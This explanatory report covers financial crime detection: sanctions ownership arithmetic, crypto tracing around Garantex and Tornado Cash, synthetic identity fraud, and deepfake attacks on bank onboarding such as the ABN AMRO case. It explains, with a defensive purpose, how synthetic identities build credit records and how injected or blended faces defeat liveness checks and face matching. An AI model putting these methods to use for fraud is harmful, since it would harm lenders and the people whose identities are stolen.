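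Transshipment means unloading goods in one country and sending them on to another, which is normal in trade but can hide where the goods are really going or came from. One insurer in the FCA's report had obtained a contractual assurance about a cargo from the customer when it sold the cover. When a claim arrived after the policy had ended, the insurer noticed inconsistencies and analysed the ship's movements itself. It suspected that the cargo was Russian oil products, and it reported the case after requests for more information failed to resolve its doubts. The ship's movements were evidence that, unlike the assurance, did not depend on the customer's honesty.

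Know-your-customer information can also help banks detect possible sanctions evasion. A retail bank noticed that a new client was receiving transfers from companies involved in regional oil transport, which didn't fit the client's declared business. The payment messages contained no explicit warning signs, but staff checked public sources, found a possible link to suspected Russian fuel shipments, and stopped the transactions.

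### How a screener adds up ownership

A company can be blocked, meaning that its assets are frozen and Americans may not deal with it, even if its name is not on any sanctions list. Under the US 50% rule, a company is blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Screeners therefore have to identify a company's owners and add up the shares held by blocked persons.

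OFAC (2014) explains that "indirectly" covers shares held through other entities that blocked persons themselves own 50% or more. Each company's holdings in the next company in a chain therefore count either in full or not at all. In an example from a legal note on JD Supra, blocked persons A and B each own 25% of company X, which makes X blocked. If X owns 50% of company Y, then Y is blocked too. A screener that multiplied the shares along the chain would find that A and B own only 25% of Y between them, and would wrongly clear it.

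Real structures mix direct and indirect holdings. In the hypothetical case below, A and B are again designated persons, and a bank wants to know whether it may pay the trading company at the bottom of the structure.

| Company | Who owns it | Share that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Holding | A 50%, others 50% | 50% | Blocked |
| South Holding | A 15%, B 30%, others 55% | 45% | Not blocked |
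| Trading company | North 35%, South 25%, B 15%, others 25% | 35% + 0% + 15% = 50% | Blocked |

The screener has to work down from the top of the ownership chain. A owns half of North Holding, so all of North's 35% stake in the trading company counts. A and B together own just under half of South Holding, so none of its 25% stake counts. B's direct 15% brings the total to exactly 50%. A screener who instead multiplied the stakes along each chain would get 43.75% and let the payment through.

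The same facts lead to a different result under British law. The UK's 2019 Russia regulations cover a company if a designated person holds more than 50% of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of its board. A holds exactly half of North Holding, so the share test doesn't cover North, and North's stake in the trading company no longer counts. British guidance also doesn't normally add together the stakes of separate designated persons unless they act jointly. The EU's guidance sets its ownership threshold at half and does add stakes together.

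The UK and the EU also have a test of control, which can catch a company that falls below the ownership threshold. The British test is met if it is reasonable to expect that the designated person could get the company run as they wish, by whatever means. The US 50% rule covers ownership but not control, according to OFAC guidance quoted in *OFAC 31 CFR 546.412*. Software can add up shares and collect signs of control, such as a director who also runs a designated person's other companies, but an analyst has to judge whether those signs amount to control.

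The arithmetic also depends on knowing every shareholder. Suppose the bank can't find out who holds B's 15% of the trading company. It can confirm 35%, but the true figure could be as high as 50%. If the software assumes an unknown owner isn't sanctioned, it clears the company without flagging the uncertainty. Reporting both figures would be safer, because the analyst would know that one missing shareholder decides the case. The name often isn't in official registers, since many cover only large holdings. The UK's register of people with significant control, for example, starts at more than 25%.

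The FCA found that in some suspected breaches, firms could not establish who ultimately owned a company, make sense of complex control relationships or connect a counterparty to a designated person. Some firms sent customers a questionnaire about sanctions exposure but used it only as self-certification, so they relied on the word of customers who might have something to hide.

### What company, shipping and trade data add

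Network-based screening looks for designated persons through their connections. The software maps companies and people, linking them by shared owners, directors, addresses or payments, and measures how closely a customer is connected to a designated person. A company with no designated shareholder on record might still share an address and two directors with a blocked company, which is a reason to ask questions.

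To map the links between people and firms, the software has to decide whether a director in one country's register is the same person as a shareholder in another's. As in name screening, birth dates are often missing and spellings often differ. If the software misses a match, the map lacks the link that would have raised the alert.

The other problem is the number of false alerts. If each company has links to 20 others, one step from a designated company leads to 20 companies, two steps to as many as 400 and three steps to as many as 8,000. Most of them will be innocent, especially if the shared address belongs to an agent who registers companies for clients. A bank can stop after one step and miss longer chains, or go further and give its analysts many more alerts to review.

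Screeners can check what a customer has declared against ship and trade data. Tracking data can show that a ship called at a port missing from its papers. The FCA saw some firms compare high-risk customers' trade before and after new sanctions to look for rerouting. Others screened the free text in payment messages for restricted goods, or kept genuine trade documents to compare with suspect ones. Some firms with large trade finance businesses were exploring the use of AI to find anomalies in the paperwork.

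The evidence that these methods work is mostly individual cases. The insurer and the retail bank used data to find suspicious trade that name screening had missed. But nobody in these cases measured how many similar shipments got through, and the FCA gives no detection rate for ownership, shipping or trade checks. In its case of controlled goods bound for Russia, the first payment went through and only a repeat payment raised the alert.

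The FCA receives few breach reports about trade sanctions. It also receives fewer reports from insurers and crypto firms than it would expect, given Russia's use of cryptocurrency and a "shadow fleet" of tankers to evade sanctions. Firms told the FCA that they often had only partial information about a transaction, so a firm that files no report may have had no breach, or may have had too little data to detect one.

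### How firms screen a wallet address

Banks keep their customers' payments confidential, so outsiders rarely see how evaders respond when a control changes. But most cryptocurrency transactions are public. They are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that shows how much each address sent to which others, though not who owns the addresses. Researchers can therefore count transactions before and after a sanction to see how people adapt.

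A cryptocurrency address is a long string of characters that works like an account number. Governments publish some addresses alongside the names of designated persons, and firms screen for exact matches to them. Fuzzy matching would be useless, because an address that differs by one character belongs to someone else. But anyone can create a new address for free, so a firm that checks only published addresses will soon miss newer ones that designated persons use.

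Firms therefore trace where the money came from. Suppose a wallet has received $10,000, including $2,000 straight from a listed address and $4,000 from a wallet that got half its money from a listed address. One common method divides the money proportionally, which gives $2,000 of direct exposure and $2,000 of indirect exposure, or 40% of the total. Unlike the US ownership rule, this method multiplies the shares along the chain. The firm then sets the level of exposure that triggers an alert.

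A screening system that flagged any contact with a sanctioned service, however small, would be easy to abuse. After the US sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of crypto, people sent small amounts from it to the wallets of prominent users, according to TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover*. Such a system would have flagged the recipients, who hadn't chosen to receive the money.

Tracing also requires knowing which addresses belong to the same owner. The US Treasury alleges that Garantex, a Russian crypto exchange, built infrastructure to hide which wallets were its own, according to Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*. A customer of another exchange could then receive money from Garantex without the screening software recognising the sender.

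The companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the tokens at a given address, even if the address is not on an official sanctions list. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) examines 2,418 frozen addresses holding about $1.41 billion in USDT and 341 holding about $108 million in USDC. More than 94% of these addresses had no matching public OFAC designation, so a firm that screened only against OFAC's list would have missed nearly all of them.

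Some frozen addresses held little or nothing, although every address in the study's final sample had previously received stablecoins. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of possible evasion. The owners may have expected the freeze and moved their money, but some could simply have spent it before they came under suspicion.

### From Garantex to Grinex

The exchange Garantex began in Estonia in 2019. It lost its licence there in 2022, and the United States sanctioned it the same year. It kept operating until a law enforcement action in March 2025. According to the US Treasury, its officers then formed a new exchange called Grinex, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2025) reports was registered in Kyrgyzstan. Garantex customers recovered frozen funds through A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble.

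The US sanctioned Grinex, the successor to Garantex, on 14 August 2025 (Willkie, *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals*, 2025). For about five months before that, Grinex could serve many of the same customers under a name that was on no US list. Name matching was unlikely to catch it, because the two names have an edit-distance similarity of only 0.63 and Grinex was a separate legal entity. Linking the two companies required finding out who had founded Grinex and where its customers and money had come from.

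Governments responded by sanctioning the whole network. According to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, the US action also covered A7 and the company that issued the stablecoin. In October 2025 the EU banned all transactions related to A7A5. In May 2026 the UK extended its sanctions to several more exchanges, including Rapira. The blockchain analytics company Elliptic had reported in February that Rapira exchanged more than $72 million in crypto directly with Grinex, according to The Hacker News (2026).

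Grinex suspended operations on 16 April 2026 and blamed a hack. Meduza's *Russia-linked crypto exchange involved in sanctions evasion suspends operations after hack* (2026) reports that the exchange put the theft at more than one billion roubles and accused foreign intelligence services. 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes a 96% fall in A7A5 trading by late July to the sanctions. The sanctions probably contributed, since they cut the token off from other exchanges, but the loss of Grinex would also have reduced trading. The network still mattered enough for the US to act against A7 again in October.

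### Tornado Cash before, during and after sanctions

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that breaks the visible link between the sender and the recipient of crypto. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, into a shared pool, and each keeps a secret. They later use the secret to prove that they made a deposit, without revealing which one, and withdraw the same amount to a new address. More depositors make it harder to tell who withdrew what. The core software runs on the blockchain, and no one can alter it or switch it off.

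The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, alleging that it had helped launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The Treasury removed it from the list on 21 March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that software nobody can change is not "property" under sanctions law. Researchers could therefore observe its use before, during and after the sanctions.

Every study found a steep fall, though the size depends on the measure and the period.

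- *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) followed the service until October 2022 and found that daily deposits fell by about 83%.
- Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the New York Fed, found a drop of about 72% in transactions.
- Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that activity on three blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month.
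- Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, found that daily transactions in the main version of the service fell by 97%.

The Tornado Cash software still worked after the sanctions were announced, so other people must have made it harder or riskier to use. Cristodaro and colleagues point to wallet providers that disabled access or displayed warnings, companies that refused to relay transactions, and the damage to users' reputations. Block builders, who assemble transactions into blocks, mostly did not exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing them generally rose after the announcement. But after a US court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, several large builders stopped including them. Two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still did.

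The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a large pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that the value held rose above its earlier level in every pool except the largest, and Wu and Bear found that deposits kept exceeding withdrawals. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months, and were still shrinking in 2025. But their own counts of deposits minus withdrawals, multiplied by each Ethereum pool's fixed amount, show that about 148,000 ETH should have remained in June 2025, roughly a quarter below 200,000. The pools appear to have kept most of their money even though they lost most of their traffic.

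Cristodaro and colleagues saw no rebound after Tornado Cash's delisting, but their data end in June 2025. According to TRM Labs, which sells crypto tracing, Tornado Cash's share of all mixing by value peaked at 59% in early 2022, fell to about 16% by the end of that year, rose above 40% by late 2025, and was just over 20% in the first half of 2026. A few large users can move such figures. On 23 July 2026, the busiest day of the year up to then, users deposited about $57 million, and one thief deposited $44 million of that in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

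Wu and Bear found that the share of the service's depositors who had received their money from centralised exchanges, which check customers' identities, fell from 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. Law-abiding users seem to have left in greater numbers, but some may have stayed and moved their money through another wallet first, so that the exchange no longer appeared in the data.

If honest users did leave Tornado Cash faster than criminals, a screener's alerts on money from it were more often correct. Wu and Bear cite an estimate that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit. Suppose that out of every $100, the honest $70 fell by 90% and the criminal $30 fell by half. That would leave $7 of honest money and $15 of criminal money, so the criminal share would rise from 30% to 68%. Alerts would be right more than twice as often, but would cover half as much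 criminal money.

Nobody knows how much of the missing half would have moved elsewhere. Cristodaro and colleagues could not observe swaps made off the blockchain or private transfers between blockchains, and they had no comparable unsanctioned mixer to use as a control. Wu and Bear found that Railgun, a mixer that checks deposits against lists of tainted addresses, increased its share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025. They also found that the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up mixers by 2025 in favour of services that move funds between blockchains. Yet they cite a study in which attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025, so many thieves evidently kept using it.

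## What is a synthetic identity, and why do fraud models miss it?

Some fraudsters and launderers invent a person instead of hiding behind a real one, such as a relative. In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, brought together 12 fraud experts to define synthetic identity fraud, because firms used different definitions and classified cases inconsistently. The group's definition, published in April 2021 according to the Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1*, covers combining personal details to fabricate a person or organisation for dishonest gain.

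The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* divides those details into two groups. Primary elements, such as a name, birth date and Social Security number, can usually identify someone when combined. Supplemental elements, such as an address or phone number, only make the identity more believable. The US government issues Social Security numbers to track earnings and benefits, but lenders also use them as general identifiers. That reliance on fixed details is one reason synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere, according to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019).

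A fraudster can create a synthetic identity by making up every detail, slightly altering a real person's details, or mixing real details with false ones. The 2019 paper gives the example of "Sam", a 30-year-old copywriter who has a wife and two children but uses a five-year-old's Social Security number.

Synthetic identity fraud differs from identity theft, in which a criminal impersonates a real person, and from the use of money mules, who let others move criminal money through accounts in their own names.

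| | Stolen identity | Synthetic identity | Willing money mule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the customer exist? | Yes, but somebody else is using the details | No | Yes |
| Who is likely to complain? | The victim | Often nobody | Nobody |
| Do the name, birth date and number match official records? | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

Some people use synthetic identities for purposes other than theft. The Federal Reserve's list of uses includes hiding a bad credit history, getting a job or a bank account while intending to pay the bills, and laundering money. A launderer may never borrow anything, in which case the bank has no loss that would lead it to investigate.

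### How an invented person gets a credit record

American lenders rely on credit bureaus, companies that collect records of people's borrowing and repayment. When a fraudster applies for a credit card under a synthetic identity, the lender asks a bureau, finds no record and usually refuses. But the inquiry causes the bureau to open a file, which then serves as evidence that the person exists. Eventually a lender approves a small amount of credit. The fraudster makes small purchases and repays them on time for months or years, and lenders raise the limits. The fraudster then borrows as much as possible and disappears, which lenders call a bust-out.

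Until the bust-out, the record looks much like that of an honest person who is new to credit, such as a recent immigrant, who also starts with an empty credit file and a low limit.

In 2013 the Justice Department charged 18 people over a scheme that had run for about ten years across 28 states and eight countries. According to the Federal Reserve, the ring created more than 7,000 synthetic identities by combining false details with Social Security numbers that the government had not yet issued. It used these identities to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards. It also set up 80 sham companies, which ran up charges on the cards and sent credit bureaus false reports of repayments. Lenders were therefore judging applicants partly on evidence the ring had supplied.

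The ring stole more than $200 million, or roughly $29,000 per identity. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty.

### Why the losses look like ordinary bad loans

A victim of identity theft notices unfamiliar charges and complains, so the lender soon has a confirmed case. When the customer is invented, the statements go to the fraudster, so no victim sees the charges. If the Social Security number belongs to a child, the family may learn of the fraud only when the child turns 18 and applies for a loan. The survey *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021) notes that synthetic identity fraud takes longer to discover and usually has no reporting route like the one for stolen credit cards.

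After the bust-out, the lender has an unpaid debt and a borrower its collectors can't find. Some real debtors are hard to find too. Investigating costs money and may recover nothing, so lenders often write off the debt as an ordinary bad loan.

The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites an estimate by the credit bureau TransUnion that lenders write off less than 30% of the likely synthetic accounts in a portfolio. The Federal Reserve infers that the rest are behaving like normal customers for now.

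When a lender mislabels synthetic identity fraud as an ordinary credit loss, it loses the chance to trace other accounts with the same number or address. After seven years the credit bureaus delete the unpaid debt, so the fraudster can use the identity again. The lender's fraud model also learns from the wrong label.

Suppose a lender has 100,000 accounts, of which 600 are synthetic. It has recorded 120 of these as fraud. The other 480 either defaulted and went into the books as bad loans or are still making payments. These invented figures show how the accounts might divide:

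| Kind of account | Synthetic | Real customers | Recorded as fraud | Recorded fraud rate | True fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a phone number or address with other accounts | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| Short credit history for the customer's age | 400 | 600 | 40 | 4% | 40% |
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 98,700 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

Suppose also that the model flags every kind of account whose fraud rate in the training data is at least 20%. Trained on correct labels, it would flag the first two kinds and catch 500 of the 600 synthetic identities, a recall of 83%. Trained on the lender's labels, it flags only the accounts that share details and catches 100, so its real recall is 17%.

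The lender won't see the 17%, because it measures recall against the 120 cases on record. The model catches 80 of those, so its measured recall is 67%. The bad labels have lowered both figures, but they also hide most of the drop in actual recall.

The lender's records would even make a better model look worse. A model that flagged the first two kinds of account would raise 1,200 alerts. By the lender's records, 120 of them would be correct, a precision of 10%, compared with 40% for the weaker model. In reality 500 would be correct, or 42%. A manager who compared the two models using those records could easily keep the one that misses five out of six synthetic identities.

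### How many do fraud models miss?

ID Analytics, a company that sold fraud detection, reported that conventional fraud models fail to flag 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants, and the Federal Reserve repeated the figure in both of its 2019 papers. The percentage is based on applicants ID Analytics had itself identified as likely synthetic, not on confirmed cases. Lenders had built the conventional models to catch identity theft, in which criminals usually move fast because they expect the victim to notice.

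The figure is plausible for such models, but it is now out of date. Lenders can buy models designed to detect synthetic identities, and those that do may miss far fewer of them. SentiLink, which sells fraud detection, scores applications separately for synthetic fraud and identity theft, and checks more than three million identities a day for over 500 clients, according to Custer (2026), in *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* SentiLink's published fraud rates can't show how many synthetic identities its model misses, because they are calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns, and a synthetic identity that it scores as genuine adds almost nothing to the total.

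### How common is it?

Published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and most come from companies that sell fraud detection. The Federal Reserve cites the consultancy Auriemma Group. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites FiVerity, an anti-fraud platform. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) reports an estimate by TransUnion, which sells fraud detection as well as credit records. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* covers a study by the research firm Datos Insights and the identity-checking company Mitek. The last two figures below come from SentiLink and from LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Evolving Threats Beneath The Surface* (2026), which analyses data from the company's clients.

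| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 2016 | Costs to US lenders, excluding losses at non-financial firms | Auriemma (consultancy) |
| Over $35 billion | 2023 | Losses, with no method given in the Boston Fed's article | FiVerity (vendor) |
| $3.3 billion | End of 2024 | US lenders' exposure to accounts that a model flags | TransUnion (vendor) |
| $2.94 billion | 2025 | US losses on unsecured credit | Datos Insights and Mitek (vendor) |
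| 0.58% of applications | Second half of 2025 | Fraud probabilities that a model assigns to US applications | SentiLink (vendor) |
| 11% of reported fraud | 2025 | Cases that client firms worldwide reported as synthetic | LexisNexis Risk Solutions (vendor) |

The $35 billion figure is about 12 times the Datos Insights figure. Some of the difference may come from scope (for example, unsecured credit excludes car loans), but nobody can reconcile the two without knowing how the larger one was calculated.

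TransUnion's figure measures outstanding balances, not losses. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment companies vet merchants, explains that an earlier figure in the series, $3.2 billion for mid-2024, is the total owed on accounts that TransUnion's model flags as synthetic. Some of those customers may be real, and some of the balances may still be repaid. The estimates could also be too low, because they cover only the types of credit TransUnion measured, according to its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026).

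Auriemma attributed up to 20% of US credit losses in 2016 to synthetic identities. A 2021 Thomson Reuters article attributed 10% to 15% of write-offs in a typical unsecured lending portfolio to them. If either estimate is right, lenders are treating a substantial amount of fraud as bad lending.

The last two rows of the table differ on whether synthetic identities or identity theft is more common. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found that synthetic identities had overtaken identity theft, which made up 6.4% of reported fraud. SentiLink put identity theft at 5.61% of applications, nearly ten times its rate for synthetic fraud. Geography explains part of the difference, because SentiLink covers the US while synthetic identities make up 48.3% of reported fraud in Latin America, according to a press release from LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026). The companies also measure fraud differently, since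 SentiLink scores every application with one model while LexisNexis Risk Solutions relies on its clients to report and label cases.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identity Fraud Risk* reports that synthetic identity fraud rose from 1.4% to 11% of all reported fraud in a single year, an eight-fold increase. If many clients had begun to label cases as synthetic that they used to call something else, the share would have risen without any extra fraud. The published shares don't show how much of the rise came from relabeling.

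### What can lenders check?

The most direct test is to ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, birth date and Social Security number belong together. The agency introduced a service for this in 2008, but the number's holder had to give written consent and the answer usually took several days, too slow for lenders that approve cards almost instantly. In 2019 the Federal Reserve reported that a pilot of an electronic version would start in June 2020.

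Checking applicants' details against official records should catch most synthetic identities, including Sam, whose birth date would be off by 25 years, and those the 2013 ring created with numbers that had never been issued. It would also stop some honest people. If 1% of them failed because of a typing error or an unrecorded change of name, a lender with 100,000 applications, 580 of them synthetic, would flag about 994 honest applicants. That is still far fewer false alarms for each real case than in sanctions screening, and an honest applicant can usually explain the mismatch.

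The check does not stop a thief who has all of a real person's details, or a money mule, so a lender that relies on it may push criminals towards those methods. SentiLink's data is consistent with this. The company found that identity theft rose from an average of 4.81% of applications in the first half of 2025 to 5.61% in the second half. Its report *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) shows a higher rate of identity theft in the first half of 2026 than any of its earlier reports, and a lower rate of synthetic fraud than a year before. But SentiLink does not attribute the change to record checks, and identity theft could have risen for other reasons.

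Lenders can also look for applications that share a phone number, address, device or Social Security number. In a case that ended in 2022, fraudsters collected post for several invented people at one commercial mailbox, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Georgia Man Sentenced to Over 7½ Years in Prison*. But a shared address proves little by itself. The 2013 ring used 1,800 mailing addresses for its 7,000 identities, or about four per address, which is no more than many households have.

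A short credit history is also a weak signal on its own, and the Federal Reserve warns that a lender relying only on it could refuse immigrants and people who had recently left poverty or prison. In the example above, 600 of the 1,000 customers with short histories are real. A better model would combine the short history with other signals, such as whether the person appeared in any public record before first applying for credit. TransUnion recommends using public records this way, and the Boston Fed notes that real people leave behind years of utility bills, phone numbers and licences.

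Lenders could find more of these links by pooling their data. In August 2026 a federal grand jury indicted a father and son from New York State, who are presumed innocent unless convicted. The IRS's *Federal grand jury indicts Pittsford father and son* (2026) names 11 affected lenders and describes about 1,072 applications that prosecutors say the defendants and others made with synthetic identities between 2012 and 2024. If the applications were spread evenly, each lender would have received about eight a year. The pattern would be much easier to notice in the pooled applications, particularly because the cards allegedly went to a few rented apartments.

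US law already lets participating banks share customer information to detect laundering and terrorist financing. The Federal Reserve found that many hesitate to do so because they fear helping competitors, breaching privacy rules or damaging their reputation. Banks also have less obligation to report fraud losses than suspected laundering.

A British scheme suggests that banks' reluctance to share fraud data can be overcome. Two large banks founded it in 2019, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which runs it, reports that it now has 13 members. They upload more than 750,000 indicators of confirmed or suspected fraud a year, up from 10,000. In 2020, about one in three of the founding banks' alerts correctly identified a mule account. The company does not give a similar figure for synthetic identities. Sharing data would also spread mistakes, since a customer wrongly flagged by one bank could have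 trouble at the others.

### Has generative AI changed the fraud?

Generative AI could make invented people more numerous and more convincing. The Boston Fed's article argues that it makes this fraud harder to detect, for example by letting criminals create records of an applicant's fictitious parents. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* argues that it increases the volume and sophistication of attacks. Neither measured the effect, and the only figure in *What Is Real?* is an eight-fold rise in 2025, which matches the LexisNexis Risk Solutions claim about shares of reported fraud.

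The evidence on volume doesn't show a surge in the US. SentiLink's average synthetic identity rate fell from 0.87% of applications in the first half of 2025 to 0.58% in the second, and every half-year it has reported lies between 0.5% and 0.9%. But Datos Insights and Mitek estimate that losses rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025. That is about 10% a year, although Biometric Update reports their estimate of annual growth as roughly 16%. CFO Dive gives their 2026 forecast as more than $3.1 billion, and losses near that figure would be only about 5% above 2025.

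LexisNexis Risk Solutions, the source of the eight-fold claim, is cautious about AI's role in fraud. Its 2026 report says that 2025 did not yet bring the "fraud storm" some had predicted. Large automated attacks that imitated human behaviour increased, but the company had no evidence linking them to any particular AI agent.

The quality of synthetic identities is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026) argues that fraud models look for anomalies, while criminals now use AI to create applicants who look statistically normal. The article offers no data, but if it is right, SentiLink's falling rate could mean either that there are fewer synthetic identities or that its model misses more of them. Forged selfies and documents raise the same problem for the checks at account opening.

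Lenders could distinguish between the two explanations by investigating a random sample of bad loans and counting the borrowers who turn out not to exist. If fewer synthetic identities were getting in, that count should fall. The answer would come late because fraudsters may wait months or years before the bust-out, so some of the accounts they opened in 2025 will still look like those of good customers.

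## How have deepfakes been used to open bank accounts?

A synthetic identity can pass a credit check because the check only looks at records. Banks that open accounts through an app usually also ask for photographs of the applicant's identity document and face, which should link the application to one living person. Applicants can get past this check with deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real.

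### What each step of the remote check assumes

Remote onboarding consists of four checks in sequence. In the first, software reads the details from a photograph of the applicant's identity document, on the assumption that the applicant's camera took the photograph with a physical document in front of it.

The software then compares the document's layout, fonts and check digits with those of genuine ones and looks for signs of editing. This assumes that a forgery looks different from a real document in a phone photograph. A clerk can tilt a card to see the hologram or feel the raised print, but these features barely show in a still image.

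The next check compares the portrait on the document with the selfie. It is reliable only if the portrait shows the rightful holder and nobody else looks enough like it to score above the threshold. Finally, liveness detection is reliable only if the video really came from the camera. Both checks are needed because a photograph of the holder could pass the face match, and any living person could pass liveness detection while using someone else's document.

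How much safer four checks are than one depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose the authenticity check, the face match and liveness detection each miss one fake in five. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of fakes (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would pass all three. But if the document is genuine and stolen, there is no forgery for the authenticity check to detect, and a video realistic enough to match the portrait may also be realistic enough to pass as live. If the document were genuine and every video that passed one of the other two tests also passed the other, 20% of fakes would get through, 25 times as many.

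### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What is false | Assumption it breaks | Checks with nothing false to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered document | The portrait or details on the document | Forgeries look different from genuine documents in a photograph | Face match, liveness detection |
| Presentation attack | What the camera films | A face in front of the camera belongs to a live person | Document authenticity, if the document is genuine |
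| Injection attack | The images that reach the software | The images come from the camera | Document authenticity, if the document is genuine |
| Blended face | The features in the selfie | Only the holder looks enough like the portrait to match | Document authenticity, if the document is genuine |

If a fraudster puts their own portrait on someone else's document, their face matches the portrait and they are in front of the camera, so detecting the fraud depends on checking that the document is authentic.

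In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a photograph, a mask or a screen. Liveness detection looks for the traces these objects can leave, such as a flat surface or the edge of a screen. An injection attack replaces the camera's output with false images, so it leaves no such traces.

CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that some criminals inject genuine photos or videos stolen from the person they are impersonating. A deepfake detector would not flag such a recording, so the bank has to establish when it was made and on which device. De Telegraaf (2024) described criminals who also used people's facial images to fool face scans and get into their existing bank accounts.

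A face that blends two people's features can pass as either of them. Suppose a system scores pairs of faces from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and accepts a match above 0.6. Two strangers score 0.1 against each other. With the usual way of measuring closeness, a face exactly halfway between theirs would score about 0.74 against each of them, so the system would accept it for both people. Real blends don't fall exactly halfway, but the example shows that a high score doesn't prove that two pictures show the same person.

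### The ABN AMRO case

ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, lets people open an account by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. In 2025 a man used doctored images of his own face to open dozens of accounts there in other people's names. Prosecutors said at the court hearing that he had opened 46, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*. Reports of the judgment put the number at 47, including one by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, carried by Drimble as *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026).

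Some of the identity documents came from social media. Others came from people who enquired about a flat to rent in Amsterdam on Marktplaats, a Dutch classifieds site, where the advertiser asked them to send a copy of their ID for verification. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by Brightside, which trains staff to resist scams, mentions older data breaches as a third source. Some of the documents may have been forged, since the charges included forgery and police found dozens of fake IDs in the man's car, according to iProov (2026), which sells face verification.

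Each selfie had to resemble the portrait on the document, and the bank's verification system accepted the manipulated photos as correct, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichting bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026). Brightside notes that public reports don't establish whether the man uploaded the selfies as files or injected them in place of the camera's output. The case therefore shows that the face match failed, but not whether the bank used liveness detection or, if it did, how well it worked.

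The bank discovered the fraud because one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie that showed a man. The altered image had some of her features, including the eyes and mouth, according to iProov. Staff noticed the mismatch and investigated, and the bank found the other accounts.

A face matcher compares two pictures and doesn't use the rest of the document, including the holder's listed sex. Checking the picture against the listed sex requires no knowledge of deepfakes, and software could do it for every applicant. The check would wrongly flag some honest applicants, including transgender people whose documents don't match their appearance. If it flagged 1% of honest applicants, a bank with 100,000 applications would refer about 1,000 of them to staff.

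A man could also easily avoid the check by using only men's documents. In this case, it caught one of about 47 applications, and the bank found the others only because it then investigated. Comparing the applications with one another might have found them sooner, since all the selfies derived from one man's face. In the geometric example, two blends of the same man with two different strangers would score about 0.59 against each other, far above the 0.1 for unrelated people but just under the 0.6 needed for a match. To find such links, a bank would need a lower threshold than for its ordinary face match, which would also flag more innocent lookalikes. It could limit these by comparing only recently opened accounts, or accounts that share a device or address.

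The scheme ran for months, and criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026). In this fraud, a caller posing as a bank employee persuades the victim to move money. Prosecutors also linked the accounts to laundering, and security cameras had recorded the man depositing large amounts of cash. When police stopped him at a border checkpoint, they found envelopes of debit cards and PINs. His phone showed that he had asked a chatbot how banks verify identity and how people might get around the checks. According to Brightside, he did not use the chatbot to make the images.

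The man told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes, although several of the photographs and documents were on his phone and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images. When the court asked how the original photographs had reached his phone, he said they might have come through links on Telegram, a messaging service.

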